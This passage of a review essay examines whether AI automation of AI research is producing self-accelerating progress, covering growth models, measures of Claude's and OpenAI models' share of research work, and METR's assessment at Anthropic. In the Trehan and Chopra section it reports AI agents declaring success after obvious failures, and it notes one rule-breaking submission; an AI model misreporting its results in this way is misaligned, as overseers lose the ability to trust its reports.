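The division works as long as *d* is below 1, meaning that past discoveries alone don't keep progress accelerating. The fraction in brackets is the return to research. In a field that progresses at a steady rate, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it without measuring *a* and *d* separately. If a field has to triple its effort every year to triple its efficiency every year, its return to research is 1.

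AI progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is above 1: the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Like the *k* that Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear physics, this product is the number of further improvements that one improvement sets off.

### Does the loop meet the condition today?

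Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into this formula. They set the return to research at 1 because, according to a 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year while the leading companies' staff and compute also roughly tripled. They set capability's response to efficiency at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with training compute. Multiplying effective compute by 2.72 therefore adds about 6.5 points, and doubling it adds about 4.5.

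That leaves research effort's response to capability, which must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each ECI point must therefore add about 15% to research effort. With a return to research of 1, a company that doubles its efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same pace. Doubling efficiency also adds about 4.5 ECI points, so those points must double the company's research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. On these numbers, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

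Progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 probably did not meet the condition. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). To meet the condition over the whole period, the 16 points would have had to multiply research effort roughly tenfold. With 9% in the formula, the product of the three terms is about 0.56, so each improvement leads to a little over half as much further improvement.

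Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their uplift, and people's work is only one input to research. If engineers work four times as fast but still wait for the same experiments, total research effort rises less than fourfold. The fourfold figure also comes from a report on Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so the uplift and the 16 points do not apply to quite the same step.

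However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. The step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 hardly helped researchers, because neither model could do useful research work, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them far more. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which would be unlikely if the models weren't becoming more useful. The recent figure could be much higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, those points would have added about 19% each, and the loop would already be strong enough.

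The least certain of the three terms is how research effort responds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" on this beyond this rough sum. They also describe a second method, which is to estimate what percentage increase in the number of copies of a model would be worth as much to a company as one more ECI point, then multiply it by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older estimates put that increase at about 15% to 30%. At those values, the loop would meet the condition only if running AI researchers took up at least half of all research spending. No company publishes that share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low, which would mean the loop is still too weak. This is only mild support for that view, because the older estimates come from two separate studies of much weaker models.

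The return to research is also uncertain. Published estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year while research effort tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, which the present 9% exceeds. If efficiency had grown 1.5-fold with the same growth in effort, the threshold would be 42%, and the present figure would be far below it. "Not yet" is still the most likely answer, but the highest published estimate would reverse it.

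The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency rests on an assumption that may be false, although it looks like the best-measured term. The figure of 6.5 measures how capability responds when a company adds compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect. But there is evidence that many recent algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until a company bought more chips, and the loop could not run on fixed compute. The reply is that researchers developed such algorithms because compute was growing fast. If it stopped growing, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit the chips they have.

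### Efficiency and capability

Standard growth models count all research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can stand in for a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this absurd for AI because it implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work AI gets done with a given amount of inference compute.

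Progress in one channel cannot make up for a lack of it in the other. Imagine that AI research consists of a hundred tasks and AI can do eighty of them. If AI becomes a thousand times more efficient at those eighty, the pace of research is soon limited by how fast people can do the other twenty. Suppose instead that AI learns to do the other twenty but becomes no more efficient. The company must then spread the same chips over more tasks. Its AI workforce stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

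Each channel has its own return, and an explosion driven by software alone requires both to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a fixed result falls about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of the logarithms of these rates, 0.92 to 0.86, or 1.07.

The estimate for capability starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. The variation in the lengths of METR's tasks suggests that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These figures give a return of 3.45.

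To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen. The runs are more useful for showing that the main doubt is whether efficiency would improve fast enough. Capability alone did so in 37% of them, and efficiency alone in 7%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

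The capability estimate is somewhat doubtful because it treats METR's 96 tasks as a fair sample of AI research and assumes that longer tasks are harder in the same way. Much of a researcher's value lies in deciding which problem to work on, and well-defined tasks don't test that. If such judgement is much harder for AI, the true return could be far below 3.45. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

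Tadepalli's result of just over 1 and the 0.56 that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' figures can both be correct. The 0.56 describes the loop as it has run lately, with people still doing much of the work. Tadepalli estimates where the loop would end up if AI kept taking over tasks at the recent rate, so the loop could be too weak today and still be on course to cross the threshold.

### Growth spurts

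Crossing the threshold may be temporary. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

Suppose half of the compute in a training run goes to one process and half to another, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes the second process ten times more efficient, the whole run uses 55% as much compute as before, an overall gain of 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement raises the overall gain only to 1.98-fold, and it cannot pass 2-fold until someone improves the first process. Rapid gains can also end because a process is nearing its own limit, as in the earlier example of chip code.

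Spurts are most likely in work that a computer can check with little computation, such as making a finished model run faster, where the computer can time the result. They are less likely in inventing new architectures, because the only sure test may be an expensive training run. A spurt might still improve AI a great deal, and it might produce a system that can work on the parts of the research where its predecessors were stuck.

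In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a very similar threshold by a different method. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder and calls the result a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. This number can rise above 1 and later fall back below it as a line of research runs out, though a major scientific advance may open a new line.

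The speed of progress is a poor guide to this number. Benchmark scores may rise steeply only because of extra staff and chips. A fairly steady rise doesn't prove that the feedback is weak, because a loop that has only just crossed the threshold speeds up so gradually at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

Studying one lab at a time may also miss it. Suppose there are two labs, and each improvement in one leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements in the same lab and 0.4 in the other, because ideas leak out and people change jobs. The reproduction number is then 1.1 for the two labs together, which is above the threshold of 1, even though it is only 0.7 within each lab.

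### The loop through revenue and chips

The argument so far has assumed a fixed amount of compute, which simplifies it but is unrealistic. Better models bring in more money, and AI companies spend it on more chips, which they use to train better models and run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say this is plainly happening already inside individual companies, although outside investors still fund most of the spending. This wider loop can produce an intelligence explosion when the research loop alone is too weak to do so.

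*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models automated AI research within a whole economy. AI helps to make goods, improve algorithms and design chips, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. Growth becomes explosive if these research and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In their column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the economists put the condition more simply: each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually yield more than a dollar of output.

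If AI automated 13% of tasks in every sector, that would be enough for explosive growth, and 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because chip research has suffered less from diminishing returns. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

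I would not lean on the 13%, a reader might say, and the economists themselves give the reason.

The calculation assumes that plentiful AI work can always make up for slow human work. If people still have to do some tasks and everything else has to wait for them, each extra AI worker adds less than the one before, and growth slows. Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important. They show that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but nobody knows whether it will. They add that dramatic change might take many decades in an economy only just above the threshold.

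This loop works only while compute keeps growing, so it differs from self-sustaining acceleration as defined earlier. It is also slower, because it has to wait for new chips.

### If AI does all the research

The condition becomes much simpler once AI does all AI research. If a new method makes AI researchers twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so progress accelerates only if the return to research is above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued in 2025 that it probably is. Ord points out that this scenario is an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, since it includes extra copies but not the chance that they also get smarter, so he thinks it may understate what could happen.

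Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how fast such an explosion might happen. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They first estimate the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 to do a day of a researcher's work. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be too optimistic.

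Their estimate of the speed uses central values from earlier studies, which put the return to research at about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, which matches the recent pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what takes a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

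One input to the calculation is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of discovery by about 2.6. Economists usually assume that the pace would less than double, because researchers get in each other's way. If the pace only doubles and the return to research stays the same, the 17 months become about 23, which hardly changes the conclusion. A return to research below 1 would matter much more, since progress would then slow down however many AI researchers there were.

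Chan and colleagues name four things that could hold the process back: diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that AI cannot take over, and work that takes a long time, such as training runs of three months or more. They find the evidence on diminishing returns fairly favorable to an explosion and the evidence on compute mixed. There is no direct evidence on the time-consuming work.

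They conclude that an explosion is possible and consistent with current knowledge. They think AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They take this point about the threshold from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, so it is not independent support and has all the weaknesses of that calibration.

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before it is clear whether an intelligence explosion will happen, since one would move faster than normal lawmaking. They recommend developing ways to slow or limit automated AI research and making emergency plans for very rapid progress. They also suggest requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Only the companies have these figures now, and publishing them would make it much clearer how close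 the loop is to the threshold.

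## How much of AI research AI now does

How close the research loop is to its threshold depends on how much AI adds to research effort, which depends on which parts of the work it can do. Research at an AI company involves choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing and running the code, interpreting the results and deciding whether to pursue the idea. In late 2026 AI writes nearly all the code at some companies and runs many of the experiments. It can design experiments better than experts when the goal is fixed and a computer can score the result. It interprets results less carefully than good researchers do, and people still choose most of the questions.

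### Writing the code

Claude's share of the lines added to Anthropic's production code rose from a few percent to more than 80% in about fifteen months. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark give the 80% figure, for May 2026, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It is probably low, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the lines not credited to Claude came from automatic tools rather than people. Anthropic put Claude's share of its code contributions in September at over 90% in an October securities filing, according to Infobae.

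The percentage of code lines written by AI is a poor measure of how much of the work it does. An engineer who types no code may still spend the day telling Claude what to build and checking the results. Checking has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. The company now also has Claude check every proposed change. In a test on old code, this reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

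Quality is harder to measure. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged which attempts had succeeded.

### Running experiments

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a short, vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Sol found the right settings, picked the chips, started the job and dealt with whatever broke. An OpenAI researcher compared this to work for a team of senior researchers. Another employee later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training and Sol only had to adapt them. He thought the work would still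 have taken two experienced researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

Sol has also improved part of the system that runs it. To save time, OpenAI has a small "draft" model guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks all at once. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, and that the resulting improvements raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%. This makes Sol's research more efficient too. The gain is modest, though, and OpenAI judged that no GPT-5.6 model reached the "High" level on its scale for AI self-improvement.

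People also often step into agents' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### Designing experiments and interpreting results

The best direct test of how well AI models design experiments is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026). It sets eight open-ended problems from AI development, on subjects such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. *TasteVal* splits the work between two agents so that coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results. The model being tested then uses those results to design its next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of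 chip time or five days have passed.

Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, at least two on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each problem as the standard and compared how much chip time people and models needed to reach the same score. The best experts needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Claude Opus 5.5. With only eight problems, the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even at the low end the model needed less chip time. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one by a human expert cost $9,123, including pay.

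The best models' efficiency on this test, meaning how quickly they reach a good answer, has doubled every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. The quality of their final answers has doubled roughly every 15 months since 2023, without a similar acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the AI submissions for new ideas by comparing them with the published literature. It found no invented component in any of them. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Like the better models, they mostly combined known methods, so the test can't show whether people are better than AI at coming up with new ideas.

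The conditions suited AI because a computer scored each submission, typically within ten minutes, while researchers at AI companies often have to work out for themselves what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The fall is not statistically significant, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had known the rule.

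Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. If researchers train the same model twice, the scores differ slightly by chance. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single gain smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake luck for progress.

Success on small experiments also may not carry over to large ones. In April, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the ideal one. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. But their result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring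 rule.

### Choosing what to work on

Researchers make small decisions all day, such as which cause of a crash to investigate first. Favaro and Clark tested Claude on 129 such decisions from real work sessions in which an Anthropic researcher had gone off course. Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, made the better choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

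Favaro and Clark picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. They also tried 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model would win about 42% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because it compares two models on the same decisions.

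AI does worse on the larger question of which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

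The same weakness appears outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Usage records also suggest that people keep these decisions for themselves. High-level planning makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's research agents produce, although its share would be small in any case because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from people in many occupations. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

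### The share of the whole job

Anthropic has tried to sum up how much of its AI research and development Claude does in one number. It published the method in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including chat messages. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken it over. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did at least a substantial part of the task in over 90% of the work, but it did none of the work entirely on its own.

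Claude rated its own contribution, which is the obvious weakness of these figures. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, because a task counts only once Claude's part in it passes a cut-off. If Claude's part in many tasks grew slightly, from just below the cut-off to just above it, the share would rise sharply. And 26% of the work need not produce 26% of the progress, since one decision about what to build next can matter more than many repairs.

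Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 expected AI to progress roughly from making people faster, to handling parts of projects under human direction, and eventually to carrying out whole cycles of research. Anthropic's figures fit the middle stage.

The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding models rose a hundredfold over six months, but this increase is much harder to interpret. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, it reached only 10%. The Decoder reported that the amount of text OpenAI's agents used grew about 22-fold. OpenAI concedes that neither figure directly measures research progress.

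By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day that its research staff worked. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time the staff worked. These figures count only hours, so eight hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent finding a better training method.

### How much faster the work goes

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, which makes surveys, the simplest way to measure uplift, unreliable. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

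Those results are now out of date because the tools have improved so much. METR could not run a similar trial later because too many developers wanted to keep using AI. It instead surveyed engineers and researchers, who estimated on average that AI roughly doubled their output. The survey is some evidence of a real gain, but it relies on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which were wrong in the trial.

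The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had found an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing. In its summary of that earlier survey, Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

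Self-reports can also mislead even when people remember correctly how long a task took. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But no one would have spent four years on those fixes, and they may be worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's best work.

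Even a correct speedup figure for one kind of work overstates the gain on the whole job. If coding takes up half of a 40-hour week and becomes ten times faster, the same work takes 22 hours, 2 for coding and 20 for everything else, which is an overall speedup of about 1.8 times. If coding were instant, the whole job would only be twice as fast.

This calculation assumes that each project needs a fixed mix of code and other work. If that were true, code output could at most double too. But in the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. So researchers must be using code in place of some of the other work, writing a lot of code that isn't worth much, or, probably, both.

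Kwa used standard economic formulas to estimate how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. If coding took half of the researcher's time before AI, output rises about 2.8-fold. If AI also uses 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, and helps less with the most important code, output roughly doubles. This is Kwa's own view, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

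The method works much less well for the autumn. Anthropic reported in its October filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. For a 45-fold rise, Kwa's formulas give an uplift of 3.7 to 12, depending on how easily code can replace other work.

AI speeds up research as a whole less than it speeds up individual researchers, because experiments also need chips. An estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cited by Kwa, implies that a 2.8-fold gain per researcher would make research about 1.8 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports a similar view from Anthropic in August, that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. If 1.8 replaces the staff's fourfold estimate in the earlier calculation for the research loop, each improvement sets off only about 0.24 of another, down from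 0.56. The loop would then have been well short of its threshold in mid-2026.

### Whether AI could do the whole job

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. In May 2026, Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, based this mainly on how quickly AI had improved at separate parts of the work:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
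|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code behind published papers (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Building systems for machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speeding up the code that trains a small language model | 2.9-fold, May 2025 | 52-fold, April 2026 |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training code in the last test four times faster. The 52-fold gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. AI did worse at post-training small models, where the best systems scored 25% to 28% and human teams had reached 51%.

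Clark relies on the overall trend and admits that every benchmark has flaws. But AI that does well on separate research tasks may not be able to combine them. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (January 2026), Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had a team of six AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed while the agents were building or testing the idea, and the fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. The agents fell back on familiar methods, drifted from the plan when the coding got hard, and lost track of long projects. They also lacked specialist knowledge, designed weak experiments, and declared success after obvious failures.

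Newer models have largely overcome the trouble with long projects, at least when the goal is clear. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving after 30 of the 40 hours of chip time, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Drifting from the plan also seems to be less of a problem now. When Opus 4.8 both designed the experiments and wrote the code, it did about as well as when a separate agent did the coding, and it broke the rules in only one of 48 final submissions. Opus 5.5's results suggest that specialist knowledge and experiment design are no longer general weaknesses either.

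AI models are still overconfident, as Fable 5.1 was when it failed to repeat its experiments. They also still rely too much on familiar methods, although the latest models adapt them more often. Clark agrees that AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but he doubts that it needs to. Researchers rarely come up with something as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Most of the time they make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and AI is already good at much of that.

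Clark's reply is strong because the calculation that limits the gain from faster coding allows a much larger gain once AI does nearly everything. If people only chose the direction of research, and that was 5% of the original work, research could go up to 20 times as fast, provided that experiments could keep up.

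## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

If AI is making researchers much faster, the models they build should be improving faster too. In November 2026, two sets of figures from inside the leading companies suggested that they were. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI published records showing its pretraining loss falling several times faster than in earlier years. Both companies were also adding staff and compute, so neither set of figures can establish self-sustaining acceleration. But they help show whether progress has sped up, and they put some limits on how much of the change AI explains.

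### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates their effort as equal to about two and a half people working full-time. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

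METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main public measure of progress is the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is also that progress has become about twice as fast, but this estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR thinks the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

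The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for choices about how to analyse them. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, a figure also reported in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggests two possible explanations for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the speed-up. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 may understate it.

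Much also depends on unreleased models. METR's scores for them kept climbing after Anthropic's big jump with Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that before METR added these scores, it was valid to argue that Anthropic had made one big jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. Adding these models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

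A jump may still account for part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the points quite well. The model's size could have caused the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's scores, cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. The company can't repeat the gain from a bigger model every few months, so the pace might later drop back. However, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which makes it hard to attribute the whole rise to size.

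The scores are becoming less reliable. The newest models get most of the questions on Anthropic's benchmarks right, so differences between models depend on the few hard questions that remain. A real speed-up at Anthropic still looks likely on this evidence, but a factor of 1.5 would fit it nearly as well as a factor of 2.

### How much METR credits to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.6. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, so the 80% describes what keeps the pace high now.

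The public can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter. The redactions weaken the 80% more than they weaken the 1.9, because readers can at least see the scores on METR's graph.

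METR disclosed limits and possible conflicts of interest in the arrangement. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

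METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". A doubling of progress with people still in charge of the key steps is what one would expect if AI greatly helped researchers but did not fully automate their work.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had already committed to a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold's two conditions in the July 2026 version of the policy. Capabilities must be advancing, or Anthropic must expect them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The cause must also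 plausibly be AI doing the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public in August, when its risk report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording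 was consistent with that figure, but readers could hardly have guessed from it how close the figure was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's May 2026 review of the previous risk report criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

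METR's data are too noisy to show whether Anthropic's progress has sped up by slightly more or slightly less than a factor of two. The baselines also differ. The policy's is the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered, while METR's is the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR notes that its estimate could be too high if the historical rate was unusually slow. In that case, Anthropic could be improving at twice METR's baseline rate and still not meet the policy's definition.

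### From doubled progress to a tenfold rise in research labour

Cotra argues that if overall progress really has doubled in speed, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Her argument has three steps, each of which raises her estimate of the speedup.

The calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. As a simple example, if each used to triple every year, effective compute grew ninefold a year, and progress at twice that pace would mean 81-fold growth. If training compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to rise 27-fold in a year. That used to take three years, so algorithmic efficiency would be improving three times as fast as before. If it had contributed two thirds of the old growth instead of half, the factor would be 2.5. Cotra puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range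 to 2 to 3 because of doubts about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it. This step assumes that training compute has stayed on its old trend, as METR believes, and that a one-point rise in the index reflects about the same growth in effective compute anywhere on its scale.

Next comes the work of finding better methods, which takes people (or AI) to think of ideas and compute to test them. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, known as Cobb–Douglas, and gives the two inputs equal weight:

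pace of discovery ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so Anthropic would need 4 to 9 times as much research labour to improve methods 2 to 3 times as fast. Cotra defines labour as the useful work that researchers and AI do together, adjusted for quality.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this and kept progress steady. After several months at double speed, researchers have used up good ideas faster than usual, while the human workforce has kept growing at roughly its old rate. AI therefore has to supply more and more extra labour to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed by now is about tenfold. She does not derive this last increase exactly and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

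A tenfold uplift in this sense is usually worth more than ten times as many people, because larger teams duplicate effort and have to coordinate. Cotra compares the uplift to putting each researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

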